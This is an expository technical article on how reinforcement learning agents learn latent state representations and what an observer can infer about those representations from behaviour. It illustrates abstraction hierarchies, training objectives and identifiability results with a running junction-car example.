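# Learning latent state representations that an agent uses for decisions, and recovering them from behaviour

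## What it means for an agent to decide on a representation of the state

An agent is anything that repeatedly takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a driver, a rat in a maze, or a program that steers a drone. Agents rarely use everything they observe. A driver at a junction looks at how far away the other car is and ignores its number plate. The quantities that an agent takes from the situation and uses to choose an action make up its representation of that situation.

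Researchers in machine learning, robotics and psychology ask how an agent comes to have such a representation, whether through training, design or experience. They also ask how an outsider who can watch the agent but cannot inspect its internals might work out which quantities it uses. This second question is hard, partly because agents with different representations can behave in exactly the same way.

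### Agents, states and policies

The usual model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the expected reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows which state it is in. The state s is the full description of the situation at one time step, and the policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state.

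In a partially observable MDP, the agent does not see the state. It gets an observation that may be noisy or may fit several states. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many different places. The agent then has to rely on its history of observations and actions, which it can condense into a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

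Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the aim as replicating an expert rather than maximising reward, since the learner gets no reward signal. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary classification, with the state as input and the action as label.

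Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it slightly more loosely, as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

### Two unknown functions

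Suppose the agent's choice passes through a representation. The agent first computes φ(s), a list of features, and a readout g then turns those features into action probabilities:

π(·|s) = g(φ(s))

The dot stands for all the actions at once. A feature is one component of φ(s), such as the distance to the next junction.

Suppose a car is nearing a junction while a rival car approaches on another road. The recorded state holds the car's distance x to the junction, the rival's distance y, the two speeds and the car's colour. The car gives way when x is greater than y and drives on otherwise, regardless of the speeds and the colour. With the rival at 20 metres, for example, it gives way at 30 metres and drives on at 12. The single feature φ(s) = x − y is enough to reproduce this behaviour, with a readout that gives way when the feature is positive.

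Published test cases are much like this one but have more features. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) simulates eleven vehicles on tracks with junctions. One of its hand-written controllers sets a vehicle's acceleration from six features, including the vehicle's speed, its distance to the next junction and its separation from other vehicles approaching that junction.

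The observer, meaning whoever tries to infer the representation, holds a record of N pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_N, a_N) and knows neither φ nor g. Bewley and colleagues treat the task as a search for two estimates, φ′ and g′, that make the total error

Σₜ ℓ( g′(φ′(sₜ)), aₜ )

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how far a predicted action lies from the recorded one. Their controllers are deterministic, so g′ returns a single action. For an agent that acts partly at random, a natural choice of ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that g′ gives to the recorded action.

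Low error alone does not determine the representation, since φ′ could copy the entire state and leave g′ to compute the action from it. Bewley and colleagues therefore admit only functions that a person can follow, with features built from named operations and a decision tree as the readout. They describe the task as a hybrid of imitation learning and state representation learning. Imitation learning alone requires only the combined map from state to action, not its division into φ and g.

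Studies differ a good deal in what the observer can record. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, also log the rewards, and they assume that every recorded number already has a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity, so their observer never has to work out distances from camera pixels. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, give their observer only the sequence of states, so it has to infer the actions too. They make this possible by assuming that the observer knows how each action moves the system. Without some such constraint, they point out, an observer could explain any movement by adjusting the assumed dynamics and would learn nothing about the policy.

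*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues, 2023) models doctors from medical records of the actions they took and the outcomes they saw. These data don't include the patient's underlying condition. For a doctor in this setting, φ has to take the whole history as its input, because no single entry in the record contains the information the doctor acted on.

### Three things that go by the name of representation

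Authors use the phrase "the agent's representation" for at least three things, and the junction car has all of them.

A representation of the state can be a grouping of states. In the action-distribution partition, two states are in the same group exactly when the policy gives them the same action probabilities. This is the coarsest grouping that accounts for everything the agent does, because merging two groups would lose a difference in behaviour, while splitting a group would not improve any prediction. For the junction car, the two groups are the states where x is greater than y and all other states. Šošić and colleagues mean something similar by an expert's state representation. They divide the state space into clusters and give each cluster one set of action probabilities.

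Bewley and Lawry also look for regions in which the agent keeps to one action, but they can split regions by expected future reward and by how the state is changing as well. Two states in which the car gives way could then be in different regions because one of them more often ends in a crash. These regions describe the car together with its road, which helps in judging performance but is more detail than the choice of action requires.

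The phrase can also mean the variables that the agent's machinery computes. The junction car's program might subtract y from x and check the sign, or keep both distances in memory and compare them at the last moment. Both programs produce the same two groups and the same actions. We can find out which variables a hand-written controller computes by reading its code, but a trained network or an animal has no such code.

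Computed variables can be finer than the partition. In one simulation by Šošić and colleagues, an agent tries to circle the origin of a plane and reverses its direction of travel whenever it strays more than 5 units out. It cannot sense its exact position, only which of sixteen regions it is in. The sixteen regions share eight sets of action probabilities, because a spot inside the limit and a spot beyond it on the opposite side call for the same heading. An observer who perfectly recovered the eight groups of regions would therefore know the partition but still be wrong about what the agent can sense.

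Finally, people sometimes use "state" to mean the true variables of the environment. At the junction these include both speeds, the grip of the road and the rival driver's intentions, none of which has any effect on what the car does. Murphy writes w for the state of the world and z for the agent's internal state, and notes that in a fully observed MDP it is common to write s for both. This shorthand is harmless in many problems, but it is a bad habit here because the question is how z differs from w.

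An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how much an agent's representation can differ from the true state. A robot stands in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and if the robot has no room to move, it stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary square. After trying to move east once and not seeing the goal, its belief state is (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45), and after a second such attempt it is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). At each step the robot is in a single square, but it acts on all four probabilities, which a log of its true position would not contain.

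The robot updates its beliefs correctly, but Hüyük and colleagues do not assume that doctors do. They fit the process by which a doctor moves from one belief to the next without requiring it to match the real course of the illness, since a doctor may hold biased beliefs or have an imperfect understanding of how the disease develops. An accurate model of the doctor may therefore be wrong about the disease, so checking it against medical fact would not show how well it describes the doctor.

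### Who wants the answer

An auditor may have to approve a controller for a safety-critical job without access to its workings, or with access to a trained network whose workings nobody understands. Bewley and Lawry address this situation, in which the auditor doesn't know whether the controller came from reinforcement learning, optimal control, evolutionary search or a programmer. They concede that analysis from the outside has inherent limits, but argue that it can still build trust and help validate performance. Šošić and colleagues add fault and fraud detection, which involves noticing when a system departs from its normal policy.

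An auditor of the junction car would be glad to learn that it ignores colour when making decisions, but concerned that it also ignores speed. At 15 metres, with the rival at 20, the car drives on whether the rival is crawling or doing 90 kilometres an hour. Many uneventful test drives on quiet roads might never reveal this.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) distinguishes interpreting an opaque controller from building a readable one. An engineer who wants a readable controller that performs well can use an opaque one to help build it, then discard the opaque one, and has no reason to mind if the two behave differently. Such differences matter to an auditor, who is looking for the faults of the original controller.

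Designers of robots that learn from people have a more practical interest. Murphy gives driving as an example of a task where demonstrations are easy to get but a good reward function is hard to write, which makes imitation attractive. A known weakness of behavioural cloning is that the copy's actions determine which states it meets next, so a small error on the demonstrated states can become a large one when the copy acts on its own. Away from the demonstrations, the robot's behaviour depends on which features it has learned to use. A robot that learned to compare distances can probably handle a junction it has never seen, but one that learned to go by the colour of the car will fail there, even if it matched the demonstrations perfectly.

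Scientists who study human and animal choice want the representation for its own sake. Hüyük and colleagues note that clinical practice varies widely between regions and institutions, and ask which actions a doctor is likely to take in a given situation, and why. Their test case is the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, where a useful finding would be, for example, how strongly a particular doctor must suspect the disease before ordering a particular test. Psychologists and neuroscientists ask similar questions about animals.

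### What an agent attends to and what it wants

None of this requires knowing the agent's goals. Two drivers who both want to cross the junction without a crash may use different representations. One may judge by distances and the other by arrival times, dividing each distance by the matching speed. Two other drivers may both use the feature x − y but act on it differently, presumably because they want different things. One gives way whenever x − y is positive, and the other, who is in more of a hurry, gives way only when it exceeds ten metres.

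Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants, which requires additional assumptions. Murphy notes that infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so the observer needs some further principle to choose among them. The standard methods also assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, for a kind of reward the observer has specified in advance. Hüyük and colleagues also object that a reward function describes the task as a whole, so it does little to explain why a doctor ordered a particular scan on a particular day.

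Many researchers expect inferred goals to transfer to new situations better than a copied policy, because a goal is a compact description of the task. Šošić and colleagues report this view but add that an observer who misreads the goal will generalise wrongly. Their own method infers a policy and a partition of the state space without a reward function, and they compared it with two methods that infer rewards.

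The result depended on the agent. On a grid version of the circling task, with 441 cells, neither reward-based method captured the behaviour. Both attached rewards to places, and no simple reward on places explains why an agent goes round in circles. A reward that also depended on the action might have done better. A second experiment used a standard grid world in which the demonstrator was optimal for a simple reward on places. There, one of the reward-based methods made the best predictions from small amounts of data, and the method without rewards overtook it only with more demonstrations. Assuming that an agent plans for a simple reward helps a lot when the assumption is true and data are scarce, but an observer has little reason to assume this of a faulty controller or a doctor with mistaken beliefs.

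## How agents learn state representations and what each kind keeps

The information that an artificial agent's representation keeps depends largely on what the agent learned to predict, which may be the best action, future rewards or the next observation. An observer who knows how an agent learned can therefore form expectations about what its representation keeps before watching it act.

### A hierarchy of groupings

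In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman unified the existing ways of grouping states in one framework. Most of their definitions use the optimal action value Q*(s,a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states each definition as a condition that must hold whenever the abstraction φ groups two states together, meaning φ(s₁) = φ(s₂).

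The loosest condition is that both states have the same optimal action. A stricter one adds that this action has the same value in both. Stricter again is the condition that every action has the same optimal value in both, bad actions included. The strictest of the set concerns what happens next. For every action a and every group of states G,

R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and Σ T(s′|s₁,a) = Σ T(s′|s₂,a),

where R is the reward, T is the probability of the next state, and both sums run over the states s′ in G. Two states in the same group then bring the same reward and the same chance of landing in each group. Researchers call this model irrelevance, and many treat it as the same thing as bisimulation, a term from computer science for systems that behave alike. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that the two differ: model irrelevance implies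 bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can merge more states.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter level, the observation-predictive representation. This representation must predict the reward and the probabilities of the next observation, and the agent must be able to update it using only the old representation, the last action and the new observation.

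To apply these conditions to the junction car, suppose it loses a point for every second until it is across, and many more if it crashes, depending on the speed of impact. Suppose also that speeds on this road vary so little that the best policy is to give way whenever the rival is nearer.

| Condition for sharing a group | What the junction car has to keep | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimal action: π*(s₁) = π*(s₂) | Which car is nearer | Everything else |
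| Same optimal action, with the same value | Which car is nearer, and the expected return of the better action | The value of the worse action, the separate distances and speeds, the colour |
| Same optimal action values: Q*(s₁,a) = Q*(s₂,a) for all a | The expected return of giving way and of driving on | The separate distances and speeds, the colour |
| Same rewards and same chances of each next group | Both distances and both speeds | The colour |
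| Same rewards and same chances of each next observation | Distances, speeds and colour | Nothing in this record |

Suppose giving way would get the car across equally soon in two states, but driving on would cause a scrape in one and a serious crash in the other. The car gives way in both, so it has to tell them apart only under the last three rows of the table.

A representation that satisfies one of these conditions also satisfies the looser ones. The conditions forbid merging some states but never require merging any, so a representation that copies the whole state satisfies all of them. The table gives the coarsest representation that each condition permits. The conditions also assume that the agent behaves optimally. For an agent that doesn't, the counterpart of the first row is the action-distribution partition, which is based on the agent's own policy. Tests for unused variables and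 methods for compressing expert behaviour work with this partition.

A representation that groups states by their optimal action is enough for acting well, but an agent may not be able to learn to act well from it. Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate this in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* with a grid world that has four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. To preserve all the optimal action values, an agent needs X, Y and the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for one of the actions. That action is never optimal, so X and Y are enough to determine the best action and its value. X alone determines the best action, but a planner that treats all states with the same X as one state arrives at a suboptimal policy, because those states have different values.

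Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error, can fail in the same way, but it finds the optimal policy if the representation preserves all the optimal action values. An agent that learns through values therefore has good reason to store more information than can be inferred from its choices. However, Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly for a policy may still succeed with the coarsest grouping of states.

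Trained networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. When an agent merges states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss in value by 2εR/(1−γ)². Here R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε. Returns in such a task cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.005.

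When the agent sees only part of the state, its belief state is an observation-predictive representation. Predictive state representations contain the same information but are defined without hidden states. They consist of the probabilities of a few chosen tests, each of which is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. The robot in the row of four squares needs only two tests, which are whether it would see the goal after trying to move east and whether it would after trying to move west. After its first unsuccessful move, both have a probability of 0.45. After the second, the probabilities are about 0.22 for east and 0.68 for west. The robot could store these two numbers instead of its belief state, because the whole belief state can be calculated from them.

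### What each training objective keeps

Engineers rarely impose these conditions directly. They train a network to reduce certain errors, and once the errors are small, the conditions hold at best approximately. For a recorded step with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, the network computes the latent states z = φ(s) and z′ = φ(s′).

To learn values, another part of the network computes an estimate Q(z,a), and training moves this estimate towards

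r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′,a′).

Training adjusts the encoder φ along with the action-value function Q, so φ has to separate states whose action values differ. If the value estimates become exact, two states can share a latent state only if all their optimal action values agree. An encoder trained only to predict the next reward can discard information that matters later. For example, while both cars are still far from the junction, the reward over the next second is the same whichever car is nearer, so the encoder need not keep that information.

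Next-latent prediction, also called self-predictive learning, trains a function f so that f(z,a) comes close to z′. A representation that predicts both its own next value and the reward satisfies model irrelevance. Ni and colleagues proved that exact optimal values can take the place of reward predictions, because the reward follows from them:

R(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′,a′)].

An agent that succeeds in learning both values and next latents thus reaches this level even if nobody trained it to predict rewards.

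Reconstruction trains a decoder to recover s from z, so z would have to store the junction car's colour and, if s were a camera image, the clouds as well. Predicting the next observation requires z to store slightly less, since it can omit anything that doesn't help predict the next image, such as a random flicker.

Ni and colleagues compared these objectives by adding between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations of simulated robots. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted latents. Agents that learned only values did worse than those that predicted observations, even though learning values never requires storing noise. So an objective determines what a successful representation must keep, but a network trained on it may still fail to learn a good representation or may keep information the objective doesn't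 require.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) fitted linear probes to two networks that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. These probes are regressions that estimate a game variable from a network's internal activity. A probe scores 1 if its estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, the probes for the ball's horizontal position scored about 0.85 and 0.81 for the two networks, but those for its height scored only 0.58 and 0.57. Probes for the paddle and the game score were almost perfect, but so were probes on the raw pixels, so only the ball results show that the networks had extracted something.

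In one of the networks, the image compressor, which was trained to reconstruct images, already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the part that predicts the future raised this by only 0.02. Zhang also shifted this network's internal activity along the directions the probes had found, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This is weaker evidence that the network uses those variables than it may appear, because large shifts in most directions would probably change the predictions too.

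Inverse dynamics instead trains the network to predict the action a from z and z′. The representation has to keep whatever the action visibly changes. For the junction car, this includes its own speed, since braking lowers it. The representation can lose the rival's distance unless the rival reacts to the car, even though the car needs that distance to decide.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) proves that inverse dynamics needs a second condition for the latents to behave like the states of an MDP under the policy that produced the data. Successive latents must identify the action just as well as successive full states do, and they must also share as much information with each other as those full states do. The next latent then depends only on the current latent and action.

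### How next-latent prediction can collapse

Next-latent prediction on its own has a useless solution. If φ gives every state the same latent, f can predict the next latent perfectly, but the representation contains no information about the state. In milder cases, the features still vary between states but become copies or mixtures of one another, so a 50-number latent might hold only a handful of independent features.

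One safeguard is to train on rewards or values as well, since a constant latent cannot predict rewards that vary. Another is to stop the gradient at the target, z′. Training then treats z′ as fixed, so each update can move the prediction towards the target but cannot make the target easier to predict. Many agents also compute the target with a slowly updated copy of φ.

Ni and colleagues extended a result from *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to show why stopping the gradient helps in a simple case. They assumed that φ is linear, with a weight matrix W, that f is always the best linear predictor, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, stopping the gradient keeps WᵀW constant throughout training. Columns of W that start at right angles therefore stay at right angles, so the features cannot merge.

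The paper's experiments with deep networks mostly agree with its theory. On four simulated-robot tasks, 50-dimensional representations lost many of their independent dimensions when the gradient could flow through the target, and far fewer when it could not. Across 20 small grid-world tasks, however, only the slowly updated copy preserved them. Representations still lost dimensions when the gradient was stopped without such a copy, a difference the theory does not predict.

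Preventing collapse does not ensure that the surviving features are relevant to the agent's decisions. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of training as a gradual spectral decomposition of the transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving between states under the current policy. Roughly, the training favours features whose future values can be predicted from their present ones. A car's colour never changes during a drive, so it is perfectly predictable, and next-latent prediction does not push the network to drop it. The noise that Ni and colleagues added was probably easier to ignore because it changed at random from step to step.

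### Selecting the variables that control requires

Another approach is to keep only the variables that matter for reward. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, start from a causal graph whose arrows show which hidden variables affect which others at the next step, and which affect the reward. A variable belongs to the action-sufficient representation if it has an arrow to the next reward or to a variable that already belongs.

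At the junction, the representation includes the two distances because they determine whether the cars crash, and the speeds because they change the distances. It leaves out the colour, which does not affect the reward directly or through other variables. The definition does not depend on any particular policy, so the speeds stay in the representation even though the junction car ignores them.

The agent isn't given this graph, so Huang and colleagues learn it together with the variables. They record observations, actions and rewards, usually under a random policy, and train a network to reconstruct and predict them from latent variables. The network has an adjustable weight for each possible arrow, and a penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Another term favours selections where the chosen variables carry information about future reward and the rest do not. They then train the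 policy on the chosen variables alone. If the missing arrows exactly match the independences in the data, the chosen variables are the smallest set sufficient for learning a policy.

In the driving game CarRacing, the method fitted 32 latent variables to 10,000 random drives and kept 21 of them. When the researchers then played unrelated videos in the background, two versions of their agent scored 938 and 954, compared with 803 for an agent based on bisimulation and 621 for Dreamer, which learns behaviour inside a model of its environment. The standard errors ranged from about 87 to 125 points, so the advantage over Dreamer is fairly clear, but the one over the bisimulation agent is not.

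The 21 variables need not correspond to quantities a person would recognise, such as speed. Huang and colleagues proved that the linear version of their model is identifiable only up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection of the latent space), and they leave the general nonlinear case open.

### How far training determines a world model

A world model is a learned simulator of the environment, and a controlled world model also takes the agent's actions as input. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, asked when training such a model recovers the true hidden state and the true effects of actions. They allow the observations to be an unknown nonlinear function of the hidden state, as long as it is invertible, so that no information is missing. The hidden state itself has to follow a linear rule,

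zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ + noise,

where A and B are fixed matrices. States, actions and noise are all Gaussian, and the distribution of states does not change over time. The learner uses next-latent prediction and prevents collapse by requiring its own latents to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

The representation is identifiable if no direction of the hidden state is too unpredictable compared with the others. Let λ be the share of a direction's variance that is predictable from the current state and action. The condition is that the smallest λ exceeds the square of the largest. If these are 0.7 and 0.8, the condition holds, since 0.8² = 0.64. If they are 0.5 and 0.8, it fails. A nonlinear function of the most predictable direction might then be easier to predict than the least predictable direction, and the network could store that function instead. The condition is sufficient but may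 not be necessary, because in simulations with four kinds of nonlinear observation, the errors changed smoothly across the threshold.

To recover the effects of actions as well, the actions must vary in every direction even when the state is held fixed. When both conditions hold, any learner that reaches the minimum error with unlimited data ends up with the latent Qz in place of z, where Q is an unknown orthogonal matrix. Its predictor for the next latent is

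F(y,a) = QAQᵀy + QBa,

where y is the learned latent. The learner has the right state and the right dynamics, but in coordinates that may be rotated.

This rotation makes it risky to interpret a single unit of a network. Suppose the hidden state consists of the two distances at the junction, x and y, which are uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, and both versions give the same minimum error. An observer who found a unit that computed x − y might conclude that the network had learned to compare the cars, when training could just as well have stored the distances separately. The geometry of the states is more reliable, since a rotation does not change how far apart any two of them lie.

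An agent as predictable as the junction car, whose action follows entirely from the state, does not meet the requirement that actions vary. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on data from a deterministic policy predicted the consequences of that policy's actions well but made large errors about other actions. A little randomness in the actions makes their effects identifiable in principle, but a small error on the recorded behaviour can still mean a much larger one on alternative actions. If the random part of each action has standard deviation σ, the error is 1/σ² times as large for some predictors, or 100 times as large when σ = 0.1.

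These guarantees apply to a learner who has unlimited data and knows the form of the hidden dynamics. It is harder for an observer to work out what another agent computed from states and actions alone.

### What agents store beyond their actions

Many reinforcement learning agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design in which both use the same representation. If the critic's errors dominate training, this representation may become poor for improving the policy, even though it is good for predicting returns. An observer who studied only such an agent's actions would miss much of the information that the representation gained from training the critic.

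Garcin and colleagues measured what happens when the two get separate representations. For an agent trained on Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, they report these changes relative to a shared representation:

| Information in the representation | Actor alone | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future return | +37% | +41% |
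| Which action was taken between two successive latents | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two latents come from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's representation held almost no information about how one moment leads to the next, while the critic's held far more. But the separate actor's representation still held more information about future returns than the shared representation did, so it did more than group states by action.

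Their assembly-line example, in which an agent accepts or rejects each part it inspects, shows how little information an actor needs. The smallest optimal representation for its actor has two values, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject, and the current value carries no information about the next part. A real network might instead recognise a training level by the number of parts on the line and remember which shape to reject there. It would make the same choices on that level, and its behaviour would differ only on new levels.

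Agents also do not always learn to store information that would help them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examined agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in an open-ended foraging world. Some of these agents were also trained to predict their own position. Without this training, position could not be decoded from the network better than chance, and the agents performed worse. Reinforcement learning alone had not produced a usable record of position, even though the task rewarded having one.

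The training objective is therefore useful evidence when several representations could explain the behaviour. If the junction car had learned by predicting values, an observer should expect it to hold some estimate of how dangerous driving on would be, even in states where it always gives way. If it had learned by reconstruction, its colour is probably represented too. The readout can ignore both, so neither needs to affect the car's present choices. But if engineers later retrain the readout for a different road, the new policy could depend on either one.

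## What behaviour can and cannot determine about the representation

An observer with unlimited records of an agent's behaviour in every state would know its policy exactly, but still could not tell which representation the agent uses, because many pairs of representation and readout produce the same policy. How much more the observer can infer depends on what they assume about the readout.

### Relabelling the features

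Take any invertible function h, meaning one whose effect another function, h⁻¹, can undo. Replace the agent's representation φ with h∘φ, which computes the old features and then applies h. Replace its readout g with g∘h⁻¹, which undoes h and then applies the old readout. For every state s,

(g∘h⁻¹)(h(φ(s))) = g(φ(s)) = π(·|s).

The new agent has different features but gives every action the same probability as before. If the junction car's feature is x − y in metres, h might convert it to feet, cube it or encrypt it. As long as the readout can reverse the change, an observer can't detect it from the car's behaviour.

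Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone cannot settle a debate among psychologists about whether people store a mental image as something like a picture or as a set of abstract statements about the object. He described a theory of either kind by three processes: an encoding E that turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T that turns one representation into another, and a decoding D that turns a representation into a response. If an invertible map f takes the first theory's representations to the second's, the second theory predicts the same responses as the first when it uses f∘E, f∘T∘f⁻¹ and D∘f⁻¹ as its three processes.

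The copy goes through the same number of internal steps, so it also predicts the same reaction times if each step takes as long as its counterpart. Anderson's example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, they might mentally rotate a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright, which takes longer for larger tilts. A theory based on statements about lines and angles can predict the same times if each step changes the angles by the same small amount.

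Anderson allowed that simplicity or physiological evidence might still favour one theory. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Two of the objections were that an invertible function need not connect rival theories, and that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. These objections are compatible with the theorem. One theory can copy another's predictions if its representation keeps every distinction the other's does and its later processes are unrestricted. Real theories often restrict both the distinctions and the processes, and when they do, their predictions can differ.

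A representation can also fit the behaviour without being a relabelling of the agent's own. A proposed representation φ′ has a readout that reproduces the agent's policy if and only if φ′ gives different features to any two states with different action probabilities. If two such states shared the same features, every readout would assign them the same action probabilities and get at least one of them wrong. Otherwise, all states with the same features have the same action probabilities, so the readout can map those features to those probabilities.

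The action-distribution partition therefore fits the behaviour, and so does every finer representation, up to a copy of the whole state. Without further assumptions, behaviour identifies only this partition, so it puts a lower bound on what the agent distinguishes but no upper bound.

The minimum is low for a deterministic agent. Such an agent gives one action a probability of 1 in each state, so with K actions there are only K possible sets of action probabilities, and the partition has at most K groups. For example, the partition for a deterministic controller that moves a robot in four directions has at most four groups, however many numbers the controller computes.

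Determinism causes a similar problem for an observer who sees only the states and must also infer the actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) studies models that explain each next state by the current state and a hidden action. It points out that if the policy is deterministic, the current state already determines the next one. A model can then predict perfectly while ignoring its hidden action, which may represent anything.

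### Telling a difference from a ratio

The feature x − y reproduces the junction car's rule if the readout makes the car give way when the feature is above 0. The feature x/y does too, with a threshold of 1. The sign of x − y also works, and it contains only the decision.

The car's choices are the same whether it uses the difference or the ratio, but the two features are not relabellings of each other, because neither can be computed from the other. The states (4, 2) and (10, 8) have the same difference but different ratios, while (4, 2) and (10, 5) have the same ratio but different differences.

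Now suppose the car chooses partly at random and gives way with probability σ(x − y), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. It almost always gives way when the rival is much nearer, almost never when the rival is much farther away, and half the time when the distances are equal. A second car gives way with probability x/(x + y), which depends only on the ratio of x to y.

| State (x, y) | x − y | x/y | First car gives way | Second car gives way |
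|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| (10, 8) | 2 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| (10, 5) | 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The first car treats (4, 2) and (10, 8) alike, and the second treats (4, 2) and (10, 5) alike. The observer can tell the cars apart without assuming anything about the readouts, because no readout applied to x/y can give (4, 2) and (10, 5) different probabilities. The observer needs about 150 choices in each state to show that the second car treats (4, 2) and (10, 8) differently, because only then does the gap between their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.56, exceed two standard errors.

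Randomness helps here only because its amount depends on the feature. If a car instead follows its deterministic rule nine times out of ten and otherwise gives way with probability 0.5, its overall probability of giving way is either 0.95 or 0.05, which leaves the same two groups as before.

Even with graded choices, the observer still can't tell x − y from its cube. The two features group the states identically, and a readout that takes the cube root of (x − y)³ before applying σ gives the same probabilities as σ applied to x − y. If the observer knows that the readout is σ, they can rule out the cube, since in the state (4, 2) it would give σ(8), or 0.9997, instead of 0.88. The observer can therefore learn more by considering only certain readouts, or only features from a short list.

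### What a softmax readout fixes

Many trained policies have a readout of a known form. The last layer of the network holds a vector w(a) for each action a and scores the action by the inner product φ(s)·w(a), a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(φ(s)·w(a)) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·w(b)).

Here φ(s) is a list of M features and b runs over all K actions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof that the probabilities in such a model determine φ up to an invertible linear map.

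Suppose a second model, with features φ′ and action vectors w′, has exactly the same policy. Choose a reference action a₀ and take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a and that of a₀. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

ln( π(a|s) / π(a₀|s) ) = φ(s)·(w(a) − w(a₀)).

The second model has the same probabilities, so for every state and action

φ(s)·(w(a) − w(a₀)) = φ′(s)·(w′(a) − w′(a₀)).

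Now pick M actions other than a₀. Let L be the M × M matrix whose columns are their differences w(a) − w(a₀), and let L′ be the matching matrix for the second model. The M equations become

Lᵀφ(s) = L′ᵀφ′(s).

If L and L′ are both invertible, then φ′(s) = Aφ(s) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A is the same in every state, so each of the second model's features is a fixed weighted sum of the first model's features.

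Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that the matrices be invertible the diversity condition. It means that the differences between action vectors point in M independent directions. K actions give only K − 1 differences from the reference action, so behaviour can determine at most K − 1 features in this way.

Suppose a car can drive on, give way or brake hard, and its features are x − y and its own speed v. Its action vectors are (0, 0) for driving on, (1, 0) for giving way and (0, 1) for braking hard. A second car might use the features x − y + v and x − y − v, with the vectors (0, 0), (½, ½) and (½, −½). In every state, the second car gives each action the same score as the first car does. An observer can therefore conclude that speed affects the choice, but not that the car represents speed as a single feature.

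If the vector for braking hard were (2, 0), the two differences would be parallel and the diversity condition would fail. Speed would then have no effect on any probability, so the car could represent any other quantity in place of speed.

When M equals K − 1, a softmax readout can represent any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, because the features can be the log-ratios themselves. For example, the car that gives way with probability x/(x + y) fits this form with the single feature ln(x/y), because x/(x + y) = σ(ln(x/y)). Its program might never compute a logarithm, though. With fewer than K − 1 features, the softmax assumption can be tested. If an agent has ten actions and two features, its nine log-ratios must all be weighted sums of the same two quantities.

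Zhang, Guan and colleagues identified a world model's latents up to a rotation. A linear map leaves more uncertainty because it can also stretch one direction a thousandfold, so it makes little sense to ask which states the agent represents as close together. A linear map does preserve linear structure, so a quantity that is a weighted sum of features in one model is also a weighted sum of features in any other model with the same policy.

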